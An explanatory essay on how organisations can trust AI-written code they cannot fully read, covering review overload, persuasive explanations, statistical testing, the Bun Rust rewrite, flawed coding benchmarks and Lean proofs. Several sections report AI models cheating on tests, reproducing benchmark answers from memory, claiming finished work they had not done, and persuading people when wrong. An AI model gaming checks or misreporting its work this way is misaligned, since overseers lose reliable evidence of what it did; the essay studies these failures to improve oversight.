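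By the end, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, and 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by automated AI rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment by the end. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but we can't tell which from the records.

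The formula shows roughly what such a change could do. Suppose 5 per cent of pull requests are bad, humans review a random selection, and they catch 60 per cent of the bad ones they see. With 1,000 pull requests a month and 89 per cent of them reviewed, 23 bad ones get through. With 3,100 a month and 68 per cent reviewed, 92 get through. Reviewers still catch the same share of the bad pull requests they see, but about four times as many bad changes reach the program unless something else stops them.

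That doesn't seem to have happened at this company, at least not visibly. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents, and that the company may have labelled safer changes as AI-written. The automated reviewers may have made up the difference, or the human reviewers may not have been catching much in the first place.

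The problem was mainly the number of AI-labelled pull requests. The evidence doesn't suggest that reviewers scrutinised them less because an AI system had written them. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, those with the AI label were about as likely as the others to get a human review. They also drew about 9 per cent more comments and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to acceptance.

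Open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. A human other than the author formally reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted ones was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, which suggests a few very productive people account for it. For contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30 per cent.

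*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that open-source projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Developers with little ownership of the code got such work approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. For work without AI, the reverse was true. Ideally, a newcomer working with an AI system would get more scrutiny, since both may know little about the project.

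Reviewers fall behind because AI tools produce so much code. The Star's *The Big Bang* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, describes a financial services company that went from 25,000 lines of code a month to 250,000 when it began using Cursor, an AI coding tool, leaving a million lines waiting for review. The figures come from the chief executive of a security start-up that was working with the company and sells to firms with this problem.

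At the 300 lines an hour assumed for the grid program, the old volume took about 83 hours a month to read, and the new one takes about 830. An engineer who can read closely for four hours a day, 20 days a month, gets through 24,000 lines. So the company needed about one such reader before and now needs more than ten, plus 3,300 hours of reading to clear the backlog. The reading rate is an assumption, but even at twice that rate the company would need about five readers.

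Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, writes the limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of outputs, *L* is the hours each one takes to review properly, and *C* is the reviewer hours available. Suppose an office starts with twice the hours it needs, hires nobody, and sees its load grow by 30 per cent a year. It runs out of reviewer time after ln 2 / ln 1.3, or about 2.6 years. Doubling its staff at the start would add another 2.6 years. Slowing growth to 14 per cent a year would help about as much, since the original staff would then be enough for 5.3 years.

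Naito calls the limit an uncalibrated hypothesis but cites some evidence of what happens when reviewers have less time. When promotions gave patent examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more, and the patents they granted were less often valid.

Naito writes mainly about patent offices, courts and journals, which have to deal with whatever people send them. A company can usually ask its producer to send less. The Star quotes Steve Ruiz, founder of the digital whiteboard company Tldraw, who closed its code to outside contributors in January 2026 after a wave of contributions that he concluded came from AI bots. The grid company could likewise refuse any change too long for its engineers to read, though it would lose some useful changes.

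### Explanations that persuade

An engineer who must approve 250,000 lines but has time to read only 24,000 will be tempted to read the producer's explanation instead. Explanations only help her if those for good outputs are more convincing than those for bad ones. If she finds both equally convincing, she will approve good and bad outputs equally often, so her approval will be no evidence that an output is good.

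AI systems can be convincing when they are wrong. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues found that a conversation was substantially more persuasive than a bare hint, such as a line saying that the correct answer is A. Overall, they found little sign that arguing for the truth gave an assistant an advantage. Flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. In another experiment, people trusted the AI advisers 83 per cent of the time and human advisers 65 per cent.

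The people in these experiments were not experts, but AI systems are also getting more persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems beat debate champions at persuasion. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

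*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint about policing, argues that explanations from general-purpose AI systems don't do what governance rules expect of them. It cites experiments in which a model's step-by-step reasoning often left out what had determined its answer. An officer who reads a risk summary can't tell whether the reasons given for it are real or just plausible. The preprint also cites a study of 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

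Explanations can still be useful if they tell the reader where to look. Suppose the producer says that the grid program never overloads a cable because one function checks every load before the schedule goes out. The engineer can find the function, read its 40 lines, and check that no other part of the program sends out a schedule without calling it. She is then relying on the code, and the explanation has saved her a search. If the producer says only that it designed the program with safety as a priority, she has nothing specific to check.

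### Keeping the skill and repeating the work

To follow up an explanation like that, the engineer has to be good at reading code, which people mostly learn by writing it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over the routine work, the people supervising it get less of the experience they need to step in when it fails. An engineer who stops writing code may therefore become a worse reviewer each year, while the company depends on her more.

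There is little evidence that people lose coding skill by relying on AI. One of the 12 AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed, a graduate student, felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. The gap between advanced programmers and beginners in the main study suggests that losing skill would matter, but it doesn't show that anyone lost any. Still, people would probably lose a demanding skill they never used, and a company might not notice until it needed someone to find a serious fault. The company could have its reviewers write some code without AI every week and accept that this work will be slower.

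Newcomers' ability to review code is probably a bigger concern than veterans'. The Star reports that recruiters increasingly look for senior engineers with experience spotting errors. Those engineers got their experience from years of ordinary programming, much of which AI systems now do. If junior engineers never do that work, it isn't clear who will be able to review the code in fifteen years.

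Even for a skilled reviewer, a proper check may take as long as doing the work. Relins and Birks compare two kinds of police tool. A face-matching system gives a score with a known error rate, and the officer adds information the system lacks, such as that the suspect was in prison that day. A general-purpose system that summarises a case file does the analyst's own job. To find a mistake in the summary, the analyst has to read the file to learn what a correct summary would contain, and by then she hardly needs the summary.

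This seems right about omissions. If the summary leaves out a witness on page 412, nothing in it will lead the analyst to that page. But it is too strong as a general claim, because the summary also contains statements she can check one at a time, such as that the caller rang at 9.40 and named her brother. She can look up both facts in a minute. She could also read a few whole files each month and compare them with their summaries to estimate how often the system leaves out something important. She wouldn't know which of the other summaries were faulty, but she could decide whether to keep using them.

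Relins and Birks want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI operationally until it can be properly evaluated for particular policing tasks. They also point out that a summary may start as a minor convenience and later become what a supervisor reads when deciding whether to act on a threat to a child. So it isn't enough to check carefully only when the stakes look high at the time.

### Who answers for an approval

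Law-makers also rely on human approval. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people oversee high-risk AI systems. Naito summarises this as being able to monitor how the systems operate and to detect and deal with anomalies. The EU has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system (National Law Review, 2026, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

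Naito objects that rules like this one assume that reviewers can examine what they approve. An engineer with 830 hours of reading to do each month can't do that, even if her job description requires it.

She can still take the blame. Madeleine Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, a person with little real control over an automated system can absorb the responsibility when it fails, which protects the company that built or chose to use it. A clear case is the employee at the wheel of the Uber test car, who bore the legal liability for a crash that the software warned of 0.2 seconds beforehand.

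A reviewer can end up blamed for a release she had no power to stop, even if nobody intended it. Suppose a grid company adds a signature box to its release form, and an engineer gets 40,000 lines of code on a Friday afternoon for a release on Monday. If she signs, the program goes live. If she refuses, her manager notes her concern and the program goes live anyway. After a blackout, hers is the only name on the form. Jarmak distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the software runs anyway, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what happens next. Jarmak recommends giving people responsibility only where they have control.

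Review is worth doing even if the reviewers aren't excellent. Dissanayake's programmers missed most of the silent faults, but they fixed 28 that had passed every automatic check they were given. If each fault would have taken a company a day to repair, fixing them saved nearly six weeks of work. Review that misses this many faults isn't enough for those that could black out a city, but few changes to the grid program are likely to contain one.

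People who review code also learn how it works. Sachin Kamdar, a co-founder of the AI agent start-up Elvex, told the New York Times that he requires a human to review all of his company's code, because otherwise nobody would know why it broke. An engineer who misses a fault during review may still find it faster later because she has already read that part of the program.

There is also a good argument for making a named person responsible for the decision. Someone who will have to answer for a blackout has a reason to ask for more time, and to refuse if she doesn't get it. The film experiments are consistent with this, since people with small payments at stake consulted the AI system less and got more answers right. But it is fair to hold her responsible only for what she had a chance to check. If she has read 24,000 of this month's 250,000 lines, the form should list which ones, and whoever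 decided to run the others unread should sign for the lines she didn't read.

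## Testing an output instead of understanding it

Someone who approves code that nobody has read needs another reason to trust it, usually that it passed its tests. *Testing* means running an output on sampled cases and observing what it does. *Understanding* means knowing how the output works well enough to predict what it will do in untested cases. An engineer who has run the grid program on 500 past storms knows what it did in those storms. If she also knows that it always keeps enough spare power to replace the two largest stations, she can predict what will happen if both fail in a storm unlike any of the 500.

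Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, produced a circuit that passed its tests for reasons he couldn't trace. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes how a computer loaded random circuits onto a reprogrammable chip, scored how well each one told a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, and bred new circuits from the best. After several thousand generations, one circuit could tell the tones apart almost perfectly. Some of its cells had no connection through which they could affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson disabled them. It worked reliably only within the span of about 10°C it had been exposed to while evolving, and it performed worse when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

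Engineers normally design digital circuits so that small differences in temperature or between cells don't matter, so a test of an ordinary chip at 20°C is good evidence about the same chip at 30°C. Thompson's circuit was not designed this way, so his tests were evidence only about the conditions he had tested. He later scored candidate circuits on several chips at different temperatures, and got circuits that worked despite both kinds of change. But to do this he had to know that chips and temperatures vary, because nobody can test for a condition they don't think to change.

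In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) used AI to design metal patterns for radio chips. A neural network predicted how each pattern would affect a signal, and a search program used the predictions to find patterns with the wanted effect. The resulting patterns look random. "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," said Kaushik Sengupta, who led the work at Princeton. But physicists understand radio waves very well, so an engineer who doesn't know why a pattern has its shape can still use the standard equations to calculate what it will do at a frequency nobody has measured. Most large programs have no comparable theory, and the only practical way to find out what they do in a new case is to run them.

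### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the grid company runs the program on *n* cases drawn at random from real use, and it fails none of them. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 per cent, because any worse program would probably have failed at least once. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*np*), so *np* is about ln 20, or 3, and the bound is about 3/*n*. After 300 tests without a failure, the company can be fairly confident that the program fails in less than 1 per cent of cases. To show a rate below one in a million, it needs about three million tests without a failure. If one test fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*.

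If each case is an hour of running the real grid, three million cases take 342 years. A simulator that simulates an hour of operation every second would take 35 days, but the cases would come from the simulator instead of the grid.

The rule holds only if the test cases resemble real use. Suppose two stations fail together in one hour out of 10,000, and the program always blacks out a city when they do. If the tests include no such hour, the program can pass all three million and still fail 100 times as often as the bound allows. A back door is an extreme case, because it might open only on one date or after one secret message, and random tests would almost certainly not include either.

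The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If the three million hours come from 30,000 storms of 100 hours each, they may provide little more evidence than 30,000 independent tests, since a program that handles the first hour of a storm will usually handle the second. The bound would then be about one in 10,000. Somebody also has to notice each failure, which is much harder when a schedule costs 2 per cent more than it should than when it causes a blackout.

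For some purposes, no feasible amount of testing is enough. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software such as flight controls, where regulators may want less than one failure in a billion hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this takes three billion hours of testing without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would need 342 years.

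Butler and Finelli also looked at ways around this. They showed that extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix faults still requires far too much testing. Another approach is to have separate teams write several versions and use the majority output. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But if 1 per cent of one version's failures also happen in the other, the joint rate is once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times higher. Showing that the versions fail independently to that degree would take about as much testing as the company had hoped to avoid. An operator who needs such low failure rates must therefore rely partly on something other than testing, such as a proof that covers every case.

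Most operators don't need anything like this. A warehouse that can tolerate one misplaced parcel in 1,000 needs about 3,000 tests in a row without a failure, which might take an afternoon.

### Choosing the candidate with the best score

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that somebody chose the output before testing it. Suppose a producer writes 1,000 programs that each fail in 2 per cent of cases, runs them all on the same 300 tests, and hands over one that passed every test. Each program has a 0.23 per cent chance of passing by luck, so about two of them will probably pass. The operator sees that the program passed 300 tests and concludes that it fails in less than 1 per cent of cases, although it fails in 2 per cent.

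Something similar happens when a producer keeps whichever candidate scores highest on a test. Each score is the candidate's real quality plus the test's error. Suppose quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner of 1,000 candidates scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6. Half of the variation in scores comes from error, so the best estimate of the winner's real quality is half its score, or 2.3.

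The test was still well worth using. A candidate chosen at random would have an average quality of 0, and even a perfect test would only have found one at 3.2. But if an operator expects 4.6 and tests the winner again on new cases, it will score only about 2.3 on average. That drop alone isn't evidence that something has broken since the first test.

Loopholes in the test cause more trouble than random error. If five of the 1,000 candidates use a trick that earns full marks without doing the job, the top scorer will almost certainly be one of those five. A perfect score is also a poor reason to stop searching, since it may be achievable only with a trick. The more candidates a producer tries, the more likely it is to find such a trick, even unintentionally.

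### A million lines that passed their tests

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it over 22 million times a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude, Anthropic's AI system, to translate Bun from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents some common memory errors. Sumner now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has a conflict of interest.

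The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days in May 2026, with about 64 copies of Claude working at once at the busiest times. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the program well would have needed about a year. The change added just over a million lines, which would take more than 3,300 hours to read at the grid engineer's pace.

Sumner didn't read them all. He watched the process, read samples of the output, and had copies of Claude look for bugs in every change. His main evidence was the old version's existing tests, which were written in TypeScript and so could run against either version. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six types of computer he was using, and he personally checked that the tests were really running.

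The translation still introduced 19 known regressions, meaning things that used to work and no longer did. In one case, Claude put in a temporary number and never replaced it, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, fewer than some real projects needed. In another, a piece of code ran in the version developers use to find bugs but was missing from the version customers get, so testing only the developers' version would not have revealed the problem.

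If the 60,624 tests had been sampled at random from real use, the 3/*n* rule would have put the failure rate below one in 20,000. But programmers choose tests to cover particular features and past bugs, and a small test project will never need 270,272 file names.

In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to the whole argument and asks why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be good enough to catch them in a million new lines that nobody had reviewed. He is right that passing tests can't show the absence of bugs, and the regressions are evidence of that. But Sumner mostly needed to know whether the new program does what the old one did. The tests are better evidence for that, because people had been relying on the old behaviour and had written many of the tests to protect it. Rust's compiler also rejects some of the memory errors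 that the tests had missed. Sumner reports that the new version fixes 128 bugs that still occur in the old one.

The tests themselves are also in dispute. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* reported critics' claim that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass. Sumner says he didn't skip or delete any tests, but that doesn't rule out changes to them. Anyone who doubts the result could run the Rust version against the tests as they stood before the port.

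Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, began using the new version in June, and Willison (2026) found signs of it in his installation. Sumner says barely anyone noticed, which is decent evidence against frequent crashes but weak evidence about rare faults, as with the buyers of the one-hose air conditioner. He also says that by early July Bun's team had done 11 rounds of security review and run its parsers, which read code and data files, on generated inputs 100 billion times. Those runs led to about 15 proposed fixes. Bun (2026) released the translated program to everyone on 20 August.

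The tests worked well, but the case was unusually favourable. An old program provided the right answers, thousands of tests already existed, and the operator knew the program well enough to notice problems. A company that asks for a grid program written from scratch has only some of these advantages.

### The case for not reading the code

Robert C. Martin, who wrote the programming book *Clean Code*, went further than Sumner. *Releasing AI-generated software* (Seemann, 2026) quotes a July 2026 post in which Martin says he reads none of the code his AI agents write, because he would lose the speed they offer. He surrounds the agents with tests and other constraints, which he says give him very high confidence. Seemann adds that Martin has since retreated somewhat from this approach.

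Mark Seemann, a programmer, was sceptical at first but remembered that reading code had never caught every bug either. He thinks testing only has to do better than people did. He also points out that the most common mistake in testing is leaving out a test, and that the programmer may not realise it. This limits how much confidence Martin can get from adding more constraints. If all his tests come from the same idea of what could go wrong, 10,000 of them may miss the same case that 100 would.

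Addy Osmani, who helps build an AI coding tool and admits that this makes him less than neutral, used to advise people to review every line of AI-written code. In *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, 2026), he argues instead that industries will stop reading most code once they have another good reason to trust it, and that how soon they do so depends on how hard it is to check unread work and to undo a failure that the checks miss. Engineers already trust some code generators because they have certified them. Certification doesn't work for an AI system that may give a different answer each time, so trust has to come from checks on its output.

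This seems right, and it applies differently to different parts of the grid program. If the fuel cost page is wrong, somebody can fix it the same day, so tests may be enough. A mistake in the part that decides how much power each cable carries can cause a blackout before anybody reacts. If that part is only 3,000 lines, an engineer can read it in ten hours, and the company has little excuse not to ask her.

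Osmani also mentions a 2013 study in which Microsoft researchers classified 570 code review comments and found that only 14 per cent were about defects. Many of the others shared knowledge or suggested better approaches, which tests don't do.

### Tests that measure something else

Even a carefully written test may reject good work or accept bad work. AI developers found this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that many of them used to compare their systems. Each problem comes with tests that the original program fails and a correct repair should pass, and with tests that check whether the repair broke anything else. The AI system doesn't see the tests.

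OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had often failed to solve. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them, or about 16 per cent of the full benchmark. In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a function named "get_annotation" that wasn't mentioned in the problem description. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

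OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but later had to withdraw the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15 to 24 per cent of cases were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow.

For an operator, the most worrying tests are those that let bad work through. The first audit was poorly placed to find them because it looked only at problems the model had often failed. The second audit found that some of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks had tests that covered so little that an incomplete repair could pass. An AI-assisted review put the share of such tasks at 4.1 per cent, and human engineers put it at 9.4 per cent. Either share is large for a benchmark that people used to make decisions about the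 safety of AI models.

Work can also pass good tests and still not be what the operator wants. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, had maintainers of three SWE-bench projects review AI-written changes. Four maintainers reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even after allowing for inconsistency in their own decisions.

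The rejected half may include working code, because maintainers can also reject changes that are confusing or hard to maintain. The AI systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Still, these projects' tests evolved alongside human review, and the people who wrote them could count on a maintainer to notice whatever the tests left out. A company that removes human review is relying on the same tests to catch problems they weren't designed to catch.

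### Passing by cheating

Sometimes an output passes a test because the producer already had the answers. OpenAI's first audit found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce parts of SWE-bench Verified from memory. In one problem, the tests required an option called "edit_only" that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 added the option from memory of a later version of the software. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that some models copied the repairs for SWE-Bench Pro problems from the projects' change histories.

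Cheating can change a result so much that it is hard to say what the tester has measured. METR (2026) tried to estimate a "time horizon" for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. The answer depended on what METR did with the attempts in which the model had cheated:

| How METR counts cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
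|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheat as a failure makes sense if the question is whether the model did the work, but the model might have managed some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving those attempts out removes most of the evidence about long tasks. Someone who saw only the score and didn't know about the cheating would have believed the highest figure.

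A system can cheat without understanding that it is cheating. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. One system learned to seek out drug-induced hallucinations in a video game because they made it look successful. The paper compares this to a cleaning robot that earns points for removing visible clutter and hides it in the wrong cupboards. But surprising outputs aren't always tricks. Another system designed quantum optics experiments that looked impossible, and some designs of this kind later worked in the laboratory, so an operator who rejected every strange output would also reject some that work.

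People cheat on tests as well. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an official emissions test and turn their pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the official test would not have revealed the excess. Researchers in West Virginia had found it by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

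### Medicines nobody could explain

Alex John London, a philosopher who works on medical ethics, thinks people ask too much of AI systems when they insist on an explanation. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he notes that doctors have often used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone discovered its mechanism, and they used lithium for mood disorders without knowing how it worked either. London thinks treatments and AI systems should be judged by whether careful studies show that they work for the purpose at hand. He also warns that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so even a good explanation can be a poor reason to trust a treatment or system.

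Two drugs given to people after a heart attack suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. Doctors had expected such drugs to save lives because patients with certain irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991) compared the two drugs with a placebo and found that 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. The drugs had passed the easier test of whether they suppressed irregular beats, and doctors could explain why that should help. The harm became clear only when researchers counted deaths directly.

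London's argument carries over to AI outputs fairly well when the final test is new and the AI producer could not have optimised for it, and badly when the producer has been trained on that test. Nobody optimised aspirin to pass a trial, and a pill can't detect that it is in one, whereas an AI producer may have been trained on thousands of similar tests and may have tried many versions against the very tests that the operator is relying on. This difference is smaller than it first appears, because drug companies also screen thousands of molecules and keep those that score best. They then have to test the winner on new patients, which removes the advantage it got from lucky scores.

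Patients also vary less than the situations a program may meet. Even so, trials miss rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular side effect, that side effect could still affect one person in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep collecting reports after approval, much as a software company can monitor a release among its first users.

### Testing the grid program

The grid company should run the final tests itself, have people who aren't working with the producer write them, and keep them where the producer can't read them. In one set of trials that Jarmak describes, a model submitted finished work every time, but independent tests found that it had solved only 44 per cent of the tasks. If the program fails, the company can tell the producer what went wrong, but each report reveals something about the tests. After a few rounds, the producer may be fitting its program to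 the tests, so the company needs new ones. It should also reserve one set to use only once, on the program it finally chooses. The company should run all of these tests on the exact version that will control the grid, in case that version is missing something that earlier ones had.

Next, the company can run the old and new programs on the same ten years of weather and demand. The new one is supposed to save fuel, so the schedules will differ in most hours, too many to check individually. The engineers can instead look for hours in which the new program keeps less spare power, or loads a cable more heavily, than the old one ever did. There may be 40 of those, few enough to study closely. This comparison can't reveal a fault that both programs share. Bun's translation, for example, copied a mistake from the old code, and the mistake was found only because the file-name limit had shrunk.

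The company also needs to test cases that have never happened. A computer can generate millions of combinations of storms, broken stations and sudden demand, including some that no engineer would think of. Nobody knows the best schedule for each of them, but the tests can check rules that should always hold. No cable should carry more than its limit. Listing the stations in a different order shouldn't change the cost, and adding a spare station should never make the cheapest schedule more expensive. If any of these checks fails, the program has made a mistake. The mix of generated cases doesn't match real use, so the company can't count them toward *n* in the 3/*n* rule.

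Finally, the company can measure its tests as it would its reviewers, by planting faults, this time in a copy of the program. It might swap a plus for a minus, ignore one cable, or read a temperature in Fahrenheit as Celsius. Suppose it plants 50 faults and the tests catch 40. The tests then miss about 20 per cent of such faults, though with only 50 planted the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent. If the same tests have found 12 real faults, there were probably about 15 in all, so three may remain. That estimate is too low if real faults are harder to find than planted ones, as they often will be. Each of the ten planted faults that the tests missed also shows where a test is missing.

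## Asking for a proof that a machine can check

Testing only shows the grid company what the program does in the storms it tests, but a mathematical proof can cover every possible storm. People usually have to follow a proof before it convinces them, and a proof about 900,000 lines of code could be much longer than the code. But the producer can write the proof in a formal language, where each step must follow one of a fixed set of rules, and a small program can check the steps. If they all pass, the company can rely on the proof without reading it or trusting whoever wrote it.

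The company can also get around the halting problem by asking for a proof that the program halts and rejecting any program without one.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that helps people write formal proofs and then checks them. It treats a statement as a type, like "date" or "whole number" in an ordinary programming language, and a proof as an object of that type. Checking a proof is much the same as checking the types in an ordinary program, which is how a programming language catches an attempt to add a date to a name.

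Suppose *p* stands for "station A is running" and *q* for "station B is running". In Lean, the statement "if *p* and *q*, then *q* and *p*" is `p ∧ q → q ∧ p`. A person or an AI system can write the proof directly, or use a command called a tactic that searches for one. Either way, the result is a *proof term*, here `fun h => ⟨h.2, h.1⟩`. This is a function that takes a proof *h* of "*p* and *q*" and swaps its two halves. Lean hands the term to its *kernel*, the small program that does the checking, which works through it like this:

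1. Assume that *h* is a proof of "*p* and *q*".
2. Then its second half, `h.2`, is a proof of *q*, and its first half, `h.1`, is a proof of *p*.
3. The pair `⟨h.2, h.1⟩` is therefore a proof of "*q* and *p*".
4. So the function turns any proof of "*p* and *q*" into a proof of "*q* and *p*". That matches the statement, and the kernel accepts it.

If the producer had written `⟨h.1, h.2⟩`, the kernel would have rejected the proof, because that term would prove "*p* and *q*" and the statement is "*q* and *p*". The kernel checks a proof with a million steps in the same way. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that an error by the untrusted system that finds a proof may make the check fail, but it can't make a false statement pass.

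The company still has to trust a few things:

- **The kernel.** It is only several thousand lines long, so experts can study it, and programmers have written separate kernels that can recheck the same proof. That is worth doing, because the developers of Rocq, another proof assistant, keep a public list of past bugs that could have let it accept a false proof. A producer that tries very hard to get its proofs accepted might find a new one.
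- **The axioms.** Most Lean proofs use at most three standard ones. A producer could add a false axiom and prove anything from it, or write "sorry", which makes Lean accept a missing step for the time being. A single command lists everything a proof assumes. Lean also has a shortcut called "native_decide", which takes the result of a compiled program on trust.
- **The machinery.** The computer has to run the kernel correctly, and the program that the company installs has to be the one that the proof is about.
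- **The statement.** It has to mean what the company thinks it means.

An engineer can handle the first three in much the same way for every proof, but the statement is different each time, and the kernel can't help her with it.

### Sorting a list

A *specification* is a written statement of what an output must do, which someone can use to check it. Suppose the company asks for a program that sorts a list of fuel costs, with a proof that it works. The specification is that, for every input, no number in the result is larger than the one after it. The producer sends a program that ignores its input and returns an empty list. An empty list has no numbers in the wrong order, so the proof takes one line and the kernel correctly accepts it.

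The engineer adds that the result must contain the same items as the input. If this means only that every number in either list also appears in the other, the producer can still turn 30, 20, 30 into 20, 30. She has to require that each number appears equally often in both. Then only one list meets the requirements for each input, so the producer can't return a wrong one.

A program can meet the specification and still take too long. One that tries every possible order until it finds a sorted one meets it, but 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, and going through them all at a billion a second would take 77 years. The specification also doesn't limit how much memory the program uses or forbid it from sending the list to a competitor, which an ordinary Lean function can't do but a function in most other languages can. If the company later sorts stations by cost instead of sorting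 bare numbers, two stations with equal costs can come out in either order, which could matter to their owners if the first one gets the work.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what the specification requires and what the operator wants. The engineer can nearly close it here because everyone agrees on what sorting is. She would have much more trouble with "keep the city supplied with power". Before the producer sees the specification, she can ask a colleague to write the worst program that still meets it. This can expose gaps in the specification, just as planted faults can expose gaps in a set of tests.

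### What verified software shows

Programmers have proved some serious software correct. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the verified core of an operating system, about 8,700 lines of C code that control what every other program may do. The proof that this code meets its specification took some 200,000 lines and about 20 person-years, including time spent building tools. Testing had found 16 defects before the team began verifying the C code, and the proof work uncovered another 144. The proof assumed that the hardware and the compiler worked correctly, though later work removed the need to trust the compiler.

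A compiler translates code people write into instructions for a chip. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues built CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its translation preserves what the program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) gave it an unusually hard test in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*. Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and ran the compiled versions. If their outputs differed, at least one compiler had a bug. They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs in compilers in everyday use.

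The researchers found wrong translations in CompCert that came from a part of the compiler outside the proof. They also found instructions containing the number −44,432 where the chip allows nothing below −32,768. The proof was valid, but its model of the chip left out this limit. The next tool in the chain rejected the instructions, so no wrong program came out. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no wrong translations, after about six years of computer time spent looking. This is strong evidence that proof works. The faults were in unproved code and in the model, as you would expect.

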